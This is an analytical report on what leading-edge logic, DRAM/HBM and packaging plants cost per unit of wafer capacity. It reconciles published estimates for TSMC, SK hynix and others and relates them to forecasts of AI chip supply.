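# What leading-edge chip plants cost, and what the total implies for forecasts of AI compute supply

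## The three kinds of chip plant and how their prices are stated

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic behind training and running AI models. Making one takes three kinds of factory. A logic fab (a "fab" is a plant that makes chips on silicon) produces the processor chips, a DRAM fab produces the memory, and an advanced packaging plant joins the two into one unit. These plants cost billions of dollars and take years to build, so a forecast of how much AI compute the world will have in 2030 depends partly on what they cost and how many companies can build. Some estimates published in 2026 put the cost of enough plants to make a terawatt of AI chips every year at $5 trillion or more.

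Totals like these start from prices in press releases, board resolutions and talks by builders, and those prices seldom cover the same things. One company quotes a price for a building and its machines, while another quotes one for a site that it will keep expanding for a decade. A consultant may include ten years of wages and electricity.

### One accelerator, three plants

Nvidia's B300 made up 63% of the accelerators the company sold in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Methodology*, the technical notes to a dataset from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. The chip starts on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across on which a fab prints many copies of a chip at once. The B300's fab belongs to TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which makes chips to other companies' designs.

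TSMC makes the B300's logic chips on a process from its 5 nm family. Labels such as 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm (TSMC writes N5, N3 and N2) name successive manufacturing generations and no longer match the size of any part of the chip. In 2026 "leading edge" means 3 nm and 2 nm. Epoch AI's median estimates for the price of a finished wafer are $20,000 at 3 nm and $17,500 at 5 nm. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that N3 reuses 85% to 90% of the tools for N5, and that TSMC is converting some of its 5 nm lines to 3 nm for that reason. Some new 3 nm capacity therefore costs far less than a new plant.

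After testing the wafer, workers cut it into separate chips, or dies. The share of dies that work is the yield, which Epoch AI puts at 50% to 85% for logic dies on advanced generations. Larger dies have lower yields because each one has more area where a defect can land. In an invented example, if a wafer holds 60 dies and 70% of them work, there are 42 good dies, enough for 21 accelerators that use two each.

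The memory comes from different companies and a different kind of fab, in which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make DRAM, the working memory of computers, on 300 mm wafers. For AI chips they stack DRAM dies, wire them together vertically and sell the result as high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes of it, about twice the 141 gigabytes on Nvidia's earlier H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Of the $52 billion that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on chip components in 2025, Epoch AI attributes $31.5 billion to HBM, $8.3 billion to packaging and $7.0 billion to logic. These shares don't measure the relative cost of the plants, because a component's price includes materials and the supplier's profit, and HBM was scarce that year.

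At the packaging plant, TSMC places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, and mounts the assembly on a base called a substrate. TSMC calls this method CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Engineers call any such side-by-side arrangement 2.5D packaging, and use 3D packaging for placing one chip directly on another. Packaging plants also measure their capacity in wafers, but these wafers carry interposers. Only a small number fit on each wafer because each interposer has to be large enough to hold the memory as well as the logic.

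Packaging has a yield of its own, and failures are expensive because the plant must throw away the good dies and memory already attached. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of packages survive in the mature version of CoWoS, and somewhat fewer in the newer version for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, to which the B300 belongs. At 95%, the 21 accelerators from the invented wafer become 20. Epoch AI's two formulas do the same sum in reverse:

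logic wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

packaging wafers = accelerators ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

A million accelerators would take 1,000,000 ÷ (30 × 0.70 × 0.95), or about 50,000 logic wafers. They would also take about 70,000 packaging wafers if 15 packages fit on each.

Epoch AI assumes that TSMC completes a logic wafer about ten weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and that the accelerator uses memory and packaging capacity about eight weeks before. A shortage at any of the three kinds of plant delays the accelerator, but logic plants have more slack for AI than the other two. In 2025 the four American designers took about 90% of the world's HBM by value and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only about 10% of its advanced logic. Epoch AI concludes that a designer short of logic wafers could outbid phone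 and PC makers for them, while one short of memory or packaging had to wait for new capacity. The slack in logic is shrinking as Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to the 3 nm process. While it lasts, the supply of AI chips can grow without equal growth in all three kinds of plant.

### Measuring a plant and its output

Plant size is usually measured in wafer starts per month (WSPM), the number of wafers a plant can begin processing each month. The 50,000 logic wafers in the example, spread over a year, come to about 4,200 WSPM. Intel's Fab 52, one of the few leading-edge plants outside TSMC, can probably start around 40,000 a month at full capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. The same article estimates about 90,000 for TSMC's 2 nm lines together by the end of 2026. This estimate is an inference, because TSMC said only that first-year 2 nm capacity would be 45% above that of its first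 3 nm process, which press reports had put at around 60,000. For scale, TechInsights' *300mm Fab Capacity to Surpass 10M Wafers per Month in 2025* (2025) projected more than 10 million wafer starts a month across all 300 mm fabs, old and new, memory and logic.

WSPM measures how many wafers a plant can start processing each month, without accounting for yield. A new plant takes time to reach its rated capacity, a period the industry calls the ramp.

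A price "per fab" can refer to one module or to a whole site, because chipmakers extend large sites in phases, each a separately built and equipped module. TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan has eight, four for 5 nm and four for 3 nm. Tom's Hardware lists the company's Arizona modules as phases of a single Fab 21, but NIST, the agency that ran the US chip subsidy programme, wrote of "three fabs" there. LaPedus's *Which Chipmakers Are Building New Fabs in '25?* reproduces a list from the trade association SEMI in which a new Micron fab in New York state, module 4 of an Intel site and phase 2 of a fab owned by the Chinese company SMIC each appear as one project. TSMC said in 2026 that it was building or converting nine phases a year, up from an average of four. Multiplying nine by the price of a new phase would count the conversions at full price.

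Forecasters usually measure demand for AI chips by electric power. A gigawatt of AI chips is enough to fill a data centre that draws one gigawatt, which would be 500,000 accelerators if each drew two kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, has given a widely repeated conversion: a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM (Kandek, 2026).

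"A gigawatt a year", by contrast, is a rate of production. On Patel's numbers, it requires about 4,600 WSPM of 3 nm capacity and 14,000 WSPM of DRAM capacity. Plants with that capacity would produce five gigawatts in five years without further spending on new capacity, so the plant cost of a compute target can't be calculated without specifying the period for meeting it.

### What a quoted price may cover

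The stated price of a chip plant usually refers to capital spending, or capex, which is money for buildings and equipment that last for years. Capex includes EUV scanners, the machines from the Dutch company ASML that print the finest layers of a chip and cost $150 million or more each, but not the electricity to run them.

Most of the price of a fab is machinery. According to Semiconductor Digest, Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a company that builds fabs, told an industry symposium that a large one costs more than $20 billion, including $4 billion to $6 billion for the facility. The facility includes the cleanroom, the dust-controlled space that has to be ready before anyone can install tools. Blaschitz's example had 40,000 square metres of cleanroom for 2,000 tools, each with about 50 connections to power, gases, water and drains. A company that announces it has completed a "shell" has put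 up the outer building and may still have most of its spending ahead.

The split between building and tools also limits how much location can affect the price of a plant. Blaschitz said that construction costs about twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan, but that the tools cost about the same in both places. If the building makes up a quarter of a plant's total cost, doubling the cost of construction raises the total by a quarter. Blaschitz's summary that building a fab in the West "costs twice as much" can therefore only be true of the construction.

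Some quoted prices include running costs. In 2023 the consulting firm BCG estimated the total cost of owning a hypothetical 2 nm fab for ten years at $35 billion to $43 billion, well above Exyte's figure. BCG's estimate includes materials, maintenance, labour, utilities and taxes as well as the upfront spending. Anyone who mistook it for a construction price and added operating costs would count those costs twice.

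Land is usually a small part of the cost, and companies may buy it separately, years ahead. A plant on an existing site can share the facilities already there. BCG estimated that extending or refitting an existing facility saves one to two years of development, and noted that some owners build extra space at first to leave room for growth. The price of the first phase then includes part of a later one. Conversely, companies sometimes quote a site's full capacity next to the cost of its first module.

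Stated costs also differ because a company may quote them before or after subsidies. When BCG wrote, the United States offered a tax credit of up to 25% of eligible capital spending, which could be worth up to $5 billion on a $20 billion plant. The cost before subsidy is the relevant one for chip supply, because someone has to pay for every tool whatever the tax treatment. The cost after subsidy affects whether the company chooses to build.

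Process research and replacement tools tend to be counted in a company's total but not in the price of a single plant. A 2 nm fab is useless without a working 2 nm process, and established producers spread the cost of developing one over many plants, which a newcomer could not do. A fab also needs more capital after it opens, because tools wear out or become obsolete. EconoTimes' *TSMC’s 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026) breaks down the $40.9 billion that TSMC's board approved in November 2026: $19.4 billion for advanced-process tools, $10.8 billion for property and leased assets, $4.6 billion for packaging together with older and specialty processes, and $6.1 billion for research and recurring equipment needs in 2027. Dividing the whole sum by new leading-edge capacity would overstate the cost of the new fabs, because some of the money is for other things.

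### Announced, approved and spent

Even when two prices cover the same items, they may describe money at different stages of commitment. TSMC's American programme has figures for each stage.

The announced sum is the largest. For TSMC's Arizona site it began at $12 billion in 2020, and *TSMC's Arizona Plants Make Cutting-Edge Chips for Apple, Nvidia* traces its growth to $40 billion in 2022, more than $65 billion in 2024 and $165 billion in 2025. A further $100 billion in July 2026 brought the "total planned investment" to $265 billion, according to a company statement that NIST published. These are running totals, so the $165 billion covered six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. Liao (2026), in a presentation for Taiwan's trade office, listed only three of those fabs beside the figure of about $165 billion. Dividing by three would give $55 billion a fab, which is too high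 because the total also included the three fabs TSMC had already announced, the packaging plants and the research centre.

Approved sums are smaller and more specific than announced ones, though it matters who approved them. Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026) reported in September that Taiwan's economics ministry had cleared $44 billion of TSMC investment in the United States since December 2020, about a sixth of the $265 billion announced. The latest $20 billion, cleared in July, was a capital injection from TSMC into its Arizona subsidiary, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion investment in Arizona unit* (2026). TSMC's own board had approved an injection of up to $20 billion in May. This is almost certainly the same money, and it is presumably part of the $265 billion as well, so anyone adding these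 figures together could count it three times.

The board also approves capital budgets for the whole company. In 2026 it approved about $45.0 billion in February, $31.3 billion in May, $29.4 billion in August (TSMC, 2026) and $40.9 billion in November, for a total of $146.6 billion. TSMC's capital spending plan for the year was much smaller, at $60 billion to $64 billion, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) confirmed in October that the plan had not changed. Approvals exceed the year's spending because the board authorises several years of construction and tool deliveries at once.

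Companies pay for capacity before it is ready. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel said that part of what data centre builders spent in 2026 went on deposits for turbines due in 2028 and 2029, and he extended the point to their suppliers. Dividing a growing company's spending in a given year by the capacity it adds that year therefore overstates the cost per unit of capacity. If a chipmaker doubles its spending every year and its plants open a year after it pays for them, this calculation gives twice the true cost.

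### Cost per thousand wafer starts

To compare plants of different sizes, divide the price by the capacity:

capital cost per 1,000 WSPM = capital cost of the plant ÷ (wafer starts per month ÷ 1,000)

Suppose two hypothetical plants each cost $18 billion. Plant A can start 45,000 wafers a month and Plant B 15,000, so Plant A costs $0.4 billion per 1,000 WSPM and Plant B $1.2 billion, three times as much. Plant B might make a newer generation of chip, which takes more steps per wafer and needs more tools. Or it might be the first phase of a building with room for three, in which case its cost per unit of capacity will fall as the owner fills the empty space with tools. The ratio does not distinguish between these explanations, so the price and the capacity have to refer to the same phases, and the capacity should be the figure after the ramp.

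The ratio also applies only within one kind of plant. A thousand wafer starts of 2 nm logic, of DRAM and of interposers produce different products, so an average across them is not useful.

An estimator who knows the cost per 1,000 WSPM for each kind of plant can convert a compute target into wafers, and then into dollars. The million accelerators in the earlier example needed about 4,200 WSPM of logic. That capacity costs $1.7 billion at Plant A's rate and $5 billion at Plant B's, before any memory or packaging. Adding the costs of the three kinds of plant gives the total capital required, which the estimator can compare with what companies and governments are able to pay. A supply forecast also requires estimates of how long the plants take to build and how quickly toolmakers can deliver the machines.

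## Estimating the cost of a leading-edge logic fab

Published estimates for 2 nm logic run from about $0.56 billion to about $1.5 billion per 1,000 wafer starts per month (WSPM). Adding a million WSPM of capacity would therefore cost between about $560 billion and $1.5 trillion. Yet the four best-known estimates all put the price of a fab at around $30 billion. Most of the disagreement is about how many wafers a fab at that price can start each month.

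### Four prices near $30 billion

The oldest of the four estimates comes from the consulting firm International Business Strategies (IBS). Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab* reports IBS's figures as $28 billion for a 2 nm fab with about 50,000 WSPM and $20 billion for a 3 nm fab of similar size. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026), an analysis for the research firm Creative Strategies, puts 50,000 WSPM at $28 billion to $30 billion for TSMC's N2 and A16, a later variant of the 2 nm generation. The same capacity at 5 nm had cost $16 billion.

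The other two estimates come from the debate over Terafab, Elon Musk's proposal to make enough chips each year to draw a terawatt of power. The brokerage Bernstein assumed that each fab of 50,000 WSPM would cost $35 billion, which Longport, an investing platform, described as a rough estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab* objected that a modern logic fab, "or rather, phase of a fab", starts only about 20,000 wafers a month and costs $25 billion to $35 billion.

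| Estimate | Price | Capacity | Cost per 1,000 WSPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBS | $28 billion | 50,000 WSPM | $0.56 billion |
| Creative Strategies (Bajarin) | $28–30 billion | 50,000 WSPM | $0.56–0.60 billion |
| Bernstein | $35 billion | 50,000 WSPM | $0.70 billion |
| Tom's Hardware | $25–35 billion | 20,000 WSPM | $1.25–1.75 billion |

Tom's Hardware is right that 50,000 WSPM is too much for one phase, but that doesn't make Bernstein's cost per wafer too low, because a 50,000 WSPM fab could be two phases costing $35 billion together. The objection works only if a single 20,000 WSPM phase costs about $30 billion, and the article cites no plant or cost model for that price. Tom's Hardware may have applied a price that the industry usually quotes for 50,000 WSPM to a plant less than half the size.

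A phase of 20,000 WSPM is also small for TSMC. The company planned more than 80,000 WSPM for the first three phases of Fab 18 in Tainan, or about 27,000 each (Patel and Ahmad, 2022, *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*). Clarke reported a target of 30,000 WSPM when TSMC marked the addition of a second module at its 2 nm site in Kaohsiung (*TSMC opens up 2nm wafer fab, races to mass production*). At 30,000 WSPM, a $30 billion phase would cost $1.0 billion per 1,000 WSPM, which closes more than half of the gap with IBS's figure.

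At the other extreme, TSMC uses "gigafab" for a multi-phase site with a capacity of around 100,000 WSPM. Some published prices can't be placed on this scale. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* gives about $10 billion and 1,200 tools for a "typical fab" but doesn't state the fab's capacity or process generation.

### What the money buys

Patel and Ahmad estimate that equipment makes up about 80% of a fab's initial cost. The Exyte figures in the previous section imply 70% to 80%, which is consistent with Quartz's estimate that the building accounts for 20% to 30%.

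*TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) describes how TSMC contracts out construction in three stages. Contractors first put up the foundations, steel frame and outer walls, then install the cleanroom, electrical systems and pipes, and finally connect each tool to its supplies. The structure is expensive for a factory because a passing lorry can shake a lithography machine enough to blur a pattern. According to Silicon Saxony, a German industry association, builders use joints and strong springs to separate the cleanroom from the rest of the building, and they avoid pillars so that tools can fill the floor. Even so, air handling, exhaust and ultra-pure water account for close to two thirds of the building's cost, Quartz reports, compared with less than a fifth for services in a family house.

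Lithography's share of equipment spending is disputed. Patel (2022), in *Can You Trust Semiconductor Capital Equipment Firms?*, compared the revenues of the large toolmakers and estimated the share at about 22% of spending on wafer-processing equipment. ASML's figures for new fabs implied an average closer to 30%. Patel's estimate is based on actual sales, but those sales include equipment for flash memory and older chips. A leading-edge logic fab needs more lithography than the average fab, so lithography's share of its equipment spending is probably between the two estimates.

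| Part of the plant | Approximate share of capital cost |
|---|---|
| Structure and outer building | 7–10% |
| Cleanroom air, exhaust, water and other services | 13–20% |
| Lithography tools | 15–24% |
| All other tools | 49–62% |

The last row covers many machines. For a 3 nm plant of 20,000 to 30,000 WSPM, Tom's Hardware counts 80 to 100 lithography scanners of all types, hundreds of tools each for etching, depositing thin films, and coating and developing wafers, and more than 100 for measurement and inspection. EUV scanners attract the most attention because they are the most expensive single items, but they account for less than a quarter of the plant's price.

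### Why 2 nm costs more than 5 nm

Bajarin's figures imply that the capital cost of a given wafer capacity rose by 75% to 88% between 5 nm and 2 nm. IBS estimates a 40% rise from 3 nm to 2 nm alone, which it attributes to the additional EUV scanners needed for the same output.

A rough calculation suggests that scanners explain only a small part of the increase. TSMC's first 3 nm process used EUV for about 25 layers, almost double the number at 5 nm, according to Patel and Ahmad. (A simplified version, N3E, cut the number to 19.) Suppose a new process needs 12 more EUV layers than the old one, and a scanner can expose 60,000 wafers a month, or about 83 an hour running nonstop. A plant of 50,000 WSPM then has to make 600,000 more exposures a month, which requires ten more scanners. At $180 million each, the starting price LaPedus gives in *Foundryecosystem Report*, they would cost $1.8 billion.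 The increase is $12 billion to $14 billion in Bajarin's estimate and $8 billion in IBS's. To account for IBS's increase, the plant would have to buy 44 extra scanners instead of ten, enough for over 50 extra EUV layers on every wafer.

The rest of the increase comes from the other tools, which have to deposit, coat, etch, clean and measure each added layer. Patel estimated that the number of process steps rose by 35% to 45% between 5 nm and 3 nm. BCG found a smaller historical increase of 5% to 15% per generation in mask layers, the patterns that lithography prints one after another. It also pointed out that extra tools need a larger cleanroom.

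The 2 nm generation also brought a new transistor. In earlier generations, the channel that carries current was a vertical fin with the gate, the electrode that switches it, on three sides. In the new gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of thin sheets, and the gate surrounds each one. A16 then moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which requires processing both sides. Bajarin argues that these two changes have made much existing equipment obsolete. Chipmakers reused 60% to 70% of their equipment at the last major transition. Bajarin says that rate is "collapsing" at the newest generations but gives no new figure.

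The 85% to 90% reuse between 5 nm and 3 nm mentioned in the previous section is higher than Bajarin's range, perhaps because the two figures measure different things, such as the number of tools and their value. Both are consistent with the move from 5 nm to 3 nm, which use the same type of transistor, being unusually cheap.

These figures give an estimate of the cost of converting a 5 nm plant to 3 nm. If a 5 nm plant of 50,000 WSPM cost $16 billion and tools made up 80% of that, it contains $12.8 billion of tools, of which $10.9 billion to $11.5 billion would still be useful at 3 nm. A 3 nm plant of the same size needs $16 billion of tools at IBS's price, so the owner must buy about $5 billion more. That is $0.1 billion per 1,000 WSPM, a quarter of the cost of a new 3 nm plant. The owner also loses 50,000 wafers a month of 5 nm capacity, which is also used for AI chips, so conversion changes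 the mix of leading-edge wafers without adding to the total. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that the company was building three new 3 nm fabs in addition to its conversions. If Bajarin is right about reuse, 2 nm capacity has to come almost entirely from new equipment.

Estimates that include high-NA EUV scanners overstate the cost of TSMC's 2 nm plants. BCG's model of a 2 nm fab assumed these scanners, the next type of EUV machine, which print finer features and sell for about $400 million each. LaPedus explains that TSMC has stayed with the standard type, partly because of the price and partly because high-NA scanners expose half the area at a time, which is awkward for large AI chips. In *台积电法说会*, an article on TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, 张 reports that the company now plans to adopt high-NA scanners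 in 2030.

### Prices of real plants

TSMC has published both the cost and the capacity of a few plants, none of them at 2 nm. Patel and Ahmad collected these figures in December 2022, and the last column of the table is calculated from them.

| Plant | Process | Price | Capacity | Cost per 1,000 WSPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 18, phases 1–3, Tainan | 5 nm | about $17 billion | 80,000 WSPM | $0.21 billion |
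| Fab 21, phase 1, Arizona | 5 nm | $12–13 billion | 20,000 WSPM | $0.60–0.65 billion |
| Fab 21, phase 2, Arizona | 3 nm | $27–28 billion | 30,000 WSPM | $0.90–0.93 billion |

The second Arizona price is the $40 billion that TSMC announced for both phases minus the first Arizona price. TechSpot's *TSMC may charge 30 percent more for chips* reports a combined output of 600,000 wafers a year for the two phases, which matches the table's 50,000 a month.

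The first two rows describe the same company and process generation, but their costs per wafer differ by a factor of almost three. That gap is as large as the one between IBS and Tom's Hardware. Patel and Ahmad warn that the Tainan figure covered only the initial build, while the Arizona figure included all spending from 2021 to 2029. The Tainan figure is also a minimum, because TSMC said in 2018 that it would invest "over" NT$500 billion.

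Neither plant's cost is directly comparable with a 2 nm estimate, but the published ratios between generations give a rough projection. Raising the Tainan figure by Bajarin's 75% to 88% gives about $0.4 billion per 1,000 WSPM at 2 nm. Raising the figure for the second Arizona phase by IBS's 40% gives about $1.3 billion. The estimates from IBS, Creative Strategies and Bernstein all fall between these two numbers, as does the bottom of Tom's Hardware's range. The low estimates therefore seem to reflect costs at large Taiwanese sites, and the high one seems to include several years of other spending on top of the cost of an American phase.

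Later announcements in Arizona fit this reading, though none includes a capacity figure. TSMC raised the site's total from $40 billion to more than $65 billion when it added a third fab, for 2 nm chips. If the whole increase was for that fab and it starts 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, it costs $0.8 billion to $1.25 billion per 1,000 WSPM. The increase could also include higher costs at the first two fabs. In July 2026 Wei said that another $100 billion would pay for "probably additional four or more fabs", including packaging plants. Four plants would average $25 billion, but packaging plants are much cheaper than logic fabs, so the logic fabs would cost more than that.

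Other companies' plants are less useful for this estimate because they lack a matching cost and capacity. There is a capacity estimate for Intel's Fab 52, but Intel has announced its Arizona spending as a combined figure for several projects. The industry summary *Fab Tracker February 2026* (2026) lists Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, as due to operate in 2026, and that of Rapidus, a Japanese start-up with government backing, as due to produce 2 nm chips in 2027. Neither plant has a price and a full capacity that clearly refer to the same phase. The tracker also lists Samsung's plan to build five logic fabs at Yongin in South Korea for $230 billion. That averages $46 billion per fab, but the spending covers 20 years, during which Samsung would have to buy tools for several generations of chips.

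The Terafab figure has the same problem. LaPedus cites a SpaceX filing that puts the project's initial phases at $55 billion, and presents this as a better estimate of a leading-edge fab's cost than $20 billion. But the filing refers to more than one phase, and the project is supposed to make memory and packages as well as logic.

### The United States against Taiwan

Some of the difference between Tainan and Arizona comes from the higher cost of construction in the United States. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said in July 2026 that construction costs four to five times as much there as in Taiwan, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's $265B U.S. Bet* (2026). TSMC had given the same ratio three years earlier, but SemiMedia's *TSMC* (2023) applied it to the whole Arizona fab. That can't be right, because tools are most of a fab's price and cost about the same in both countries.

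Exyte's ratio of about two, reported by Semiconductor Digest, is far below Huang's. Exyte was probably describing a typical project, while Huang was comparing TSMC's Arizona site with its own unusually efficient building programme in Taiwan. A plant that costs $10 billion in Taiwan, with $8 billion for tools and $2 billion for the building, would cost $12 billion in the United States on Exyte's ratio and $16 billion to $18 billion on Huang's.

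The premium is smaller if the building's usual 20% to 30% share of the total applies to American plants. If construction costs four and a half times as much in the United States as in Taiwan, a $10 billion American plant with a $2.5 billion building would cost about $8.1 billion in Taiwan. The American plant would then be only 24% more expensive, or 14% using Exyte's ratio. The premium could therefore be anywhere from 14% to 80%, depending on which construction ratio is right and which country's plants the building share applies to.

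TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025) is often cited for a much smaller gap. It models individual tools and process steps, and puts the cost of processing a wafer in Arizona less than 10% above the cost in Taiwan. Equipment makes up well over two thirds of that cost and labour less than 2%, so higher American wages hardly matter. But a fab can cost much more to build than a comparable one elsewhere without a similar increase in cost per wafer, because companies write off buildings over a much longer period than tools. The 10% figure is therefore useful for judging whether Arizona can compete, but not for estimating capital needs.

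TechInsights also argues that the highest published premiums apply to the first fab at a new site, with an inexperienced workforce. If so, costs should fall as TSMC adds phases. Patel and colleagues report that each Arizona module has its own fab building and utility plant and shares only the site's backbone infrastructure, so the savings from sharing facilities may be modest. Huang was still quoting four to five times in 2026, after TSMC had finished two of the buildings.

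Arizona's first phase cost 2.8 times as much per wafer as Tainan, and even a premium of 80% would account for only a factor of 1.8. The remaining factor of about 1.6 most likely comes from the years of additional spending included in the Arizona total.

### TSMC's spending divided by the capacity it adds

TSMC's budget allows a test at 2 nm itself. The company said in July that 70% to 80% of its 2026 capital spending, or $42 billion to $51 billion, would go to advanced processes. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC intends to raise its capacity for N2 and A16 by 70% a year through 2028. Growth at that rate from the estimated 90,000 wafer starts per month at the end of 2026 would add 63,000 in 2027 and 107,000 in 2028.

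At $1.5 billion per 1,000 WSPM, the additions would cost about $95 billion for 2027 and $160 billion for 2028. The 2027 figure exceeds TSMC's entire capital budget for 2026. The 2028 figure is far above the company's expected spending in 2027, which analysts put at $75 billion to $90 billion, according to 张. Unless TSMC badly misses its capacity targets, it must be paying far less than Tom's Hardware's price for most of its new plants.

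Dividing TSMC's 2026 spending on advanced processes by the 2 nm capacity due to be added in 2027 gives a cost of $0.67 billion to $0.81 billion per 1,000 WSPM. Dividing it by the larger addition due in 2028 gives $0.39 billion to $0.48 billion. The estimate depends this much on the choice of year because TSMC pays for capacity well before it opens.

Some of the spending also goes to 3 nm. TSMC has been expanding its combined 3 nm and 5 nm capacity by 25% a year and plans to continue at that rate through 2027. Patel and Ahmad put its 5 nm capacity at over 120,000 WSPM in 2022, when 3 nm production had barely begun. Growth of 25% a year from that base would add about 73,000 WSPM in 2027. Including this capacity in the total lowers the cost to between $0.31 billion and $0.38 billion per 1,000 WSPM, for a mix of generations.

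These results are averages for a company that builds mostly in Taiwan, and they depend on a starting capacity that journalists inferred. TSMC also gets more wafers out of tools it already owns, through better scheduling and less idle time, so some of the new capacity needs little new spending. A company without existing fabs can't add capacity this way. The division is more useful for ruling out high costs for TSMC than for estimating the price of a single new plant.

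### Low, central and high figures

Reasonable estimates for 2 nm capacity are $0.5 billion (low), $0.8 billion (central) and $1.5 billion (high) per 1,000 WSPM. At those rates, a phase of 25,000 WSPM would cost $12.5 billion, $20 billion or $37.5 billion. These estimates cover capital spending before subsidies and exclude land and process development.

The low figure suits an established company adding phases at large sites in Taiwan. It is a little below IBS's estimate because TSMC's spending suggests lower costs. The projection from Tainan and some of the spending ratios are lower still, but the Tainan price was a minimum, and productivity gains and earlier investment reduce the ratios.

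The central figure of $0.8 billion assumes that new capacity is split equally between Taiwan and the United States. Taiwanese capacity at $0.6 billion matches the top of Bajarin's range, and a premium of 60% to 80% brings American capacity to about $1.0 billion. The equal split is a judgement. TrendForce cites a forecast that Arizona will have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and beyond, which would lower the average to $0.72 billion, close to Bernstein's figure. A higher American share is reasonable for a programme that goes well beyond TSMC's plans, since Intel, Samsung and Terafab are all building or proposing leading-edge plants in the United States.

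The high figure of $1.5 billion is for a newcomer building its first phases in the United States. The projection from Arizona's second phase was $1.3 billion for a company with decades of experience, and BCG expects new entrants to build more slowly and at greater cost. The high figure would be hard to reconcile with TSMC's accounts if it were an average for the whole industry.

Many AI chips, including Nvidia's Rubin generation, will use 3 nm wafers for some years. IBS's two prices suggest that 3 nm capacity costs about 70% as much as 2 nm capacity, so the central estimate for a new 3 nm plant is a little under $0.6 billion per 1,000 WSPM.

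## Estimating the cost of DRAM and HBM capacity

New DRAM capacity costs roughly $0.25 billion per 1,000 WSPM, a little under a third of the central estimate for 2 nm logic. Tom's Hardware's analysis of Terafab gives a lower figure. It estimates that a modern DRAM fab has a capacity of 100,000 to 200,000 WSPM and costs at least $20 billion, or about $0.13 billion per 1,000 WSPM at the middle of that range. That is a minimum, and the memory makers' own announcements imply higher costs. The Tom's Hardware estimate also covers only wafer production. A wafer used for HBM yields much less memory than one used for ordinary DRAM, so an AI chip needs more DRAM capacity than the same number of gigabytes of ordinary DRAM would.

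### Why DRAM capacity costs less than logic capacity

A DRAM chip consists mostly of billions of copies of one small circuit, a transistor and a capacitor that together store one bit. It needs fewer layers of wiring than a processor, and fewer of its layers are fine enough to require EUV. DRAM makers use EUV for only a handful of layers, compared with 19 to 25 in TSMC's 3 nm process, and print the rest with older, cheaper scanners.

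EUV scanners account for little of the difference in cost between DRAM and logic plants. If a DRAM process has five EUV layers and a logic process has 25, a DRAM plant running at 100,000 WSPM makes 500,000 EUV exposures a month and a logic plant of the same capacity makes 2.5 million. Using the earlier 2 nm figures of 60,000 exposures a month and $180 million per scanner, the DRAM plant needs about eight scanners and the logic plant about 42. The extra scanners cost about $6 billion, or $0.06 billion per 1,000 WSPM, while the central estimates for the two kinds of plant differ by $0.55 billion per 1,000 WSPM. Other tools account for most of that gap, as they do for the rise in cost between logic generations.

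DRAM makers still buy many EUV scanners. In *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), a filing for its American share offering, SK hynix sets aside about 11.9 trillion won for scanners due by the end of 2027. That is $7.9 billion at 1,500 won to the dollar, which is close to the average rate in the first half of 2026. It would buy at most 44 scanners at $180 million each.

A DRAM fab also makes a few products in enormous volumes, whereas a foundry such as TSMC makes many designs for many customers. The DRAM fab's owner can therefore dedicate large groups of identical tools to the same steps and keep them busy. SK hynix says its fabs run at full utilisation all year. Memory from different suppliers is largely interchangeable, so the makers compete on cost per bit, which favours very large plants. Borecraft's *Samsung’s P4 HBM pivot tightens the 2027 DRAM crunch* (2026) cites Korean reports that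 a single new line at Samsung's P4 plant in Pyeongtaek will reach 100,000 to 120,000 WSPM. That is as much as one of TSMC's multi-phase gigafabs.

### Prices of real DRAM fabs

SK hynix has announced the costs of two new DRAM fabs in South Korea, and the Korean press has reported their capacities. The smaller is M15X in Cheongju. In 2024 SK hynix said the building would cost 5.3 trillion won and the total with equipment would be more than 20 trillion won, or about $13 billion. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly to Double DRAM Capacity to 1M Monthly Wafers* (2026), citing the Korean outlet The Elec, gives an initial capacity of 40,000 WSPM, rising to about 80,000 in 2027. At the larger capacity, M15X costs at least $0.17 billion per 1,000 WSPM.

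The larger plant is the first of four fabs at Yongin. In February 2026 SK hynix raised the plant's construction budget to about 31 trillion won, which pays for two building shells and six cleanrooms but not equipment installation. Yi's *SK hynix invests $15.1B to build first fab plant* reports a projection of another 120 trillion won for equipment, for a total of about 150 trillion won, or $100 billion. The Elec puts the plant's capacity at 360,000 WSPM by the first half of 2030, or 60,000 per cleanroom.

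| Plant | Price | Capacity | Cost per 1,000 WSPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware's typical DRAM fab | at least $20 billion | 150,000 WSPM (midpoint) | at least $0.13 billion |
| M15X, building and tools | over $13 billion | 80,000 WSPM | over $0.17 billion |
| Yongin fab 1, building only | $21 billion | 360,000 WSPM | $0.06 billion |
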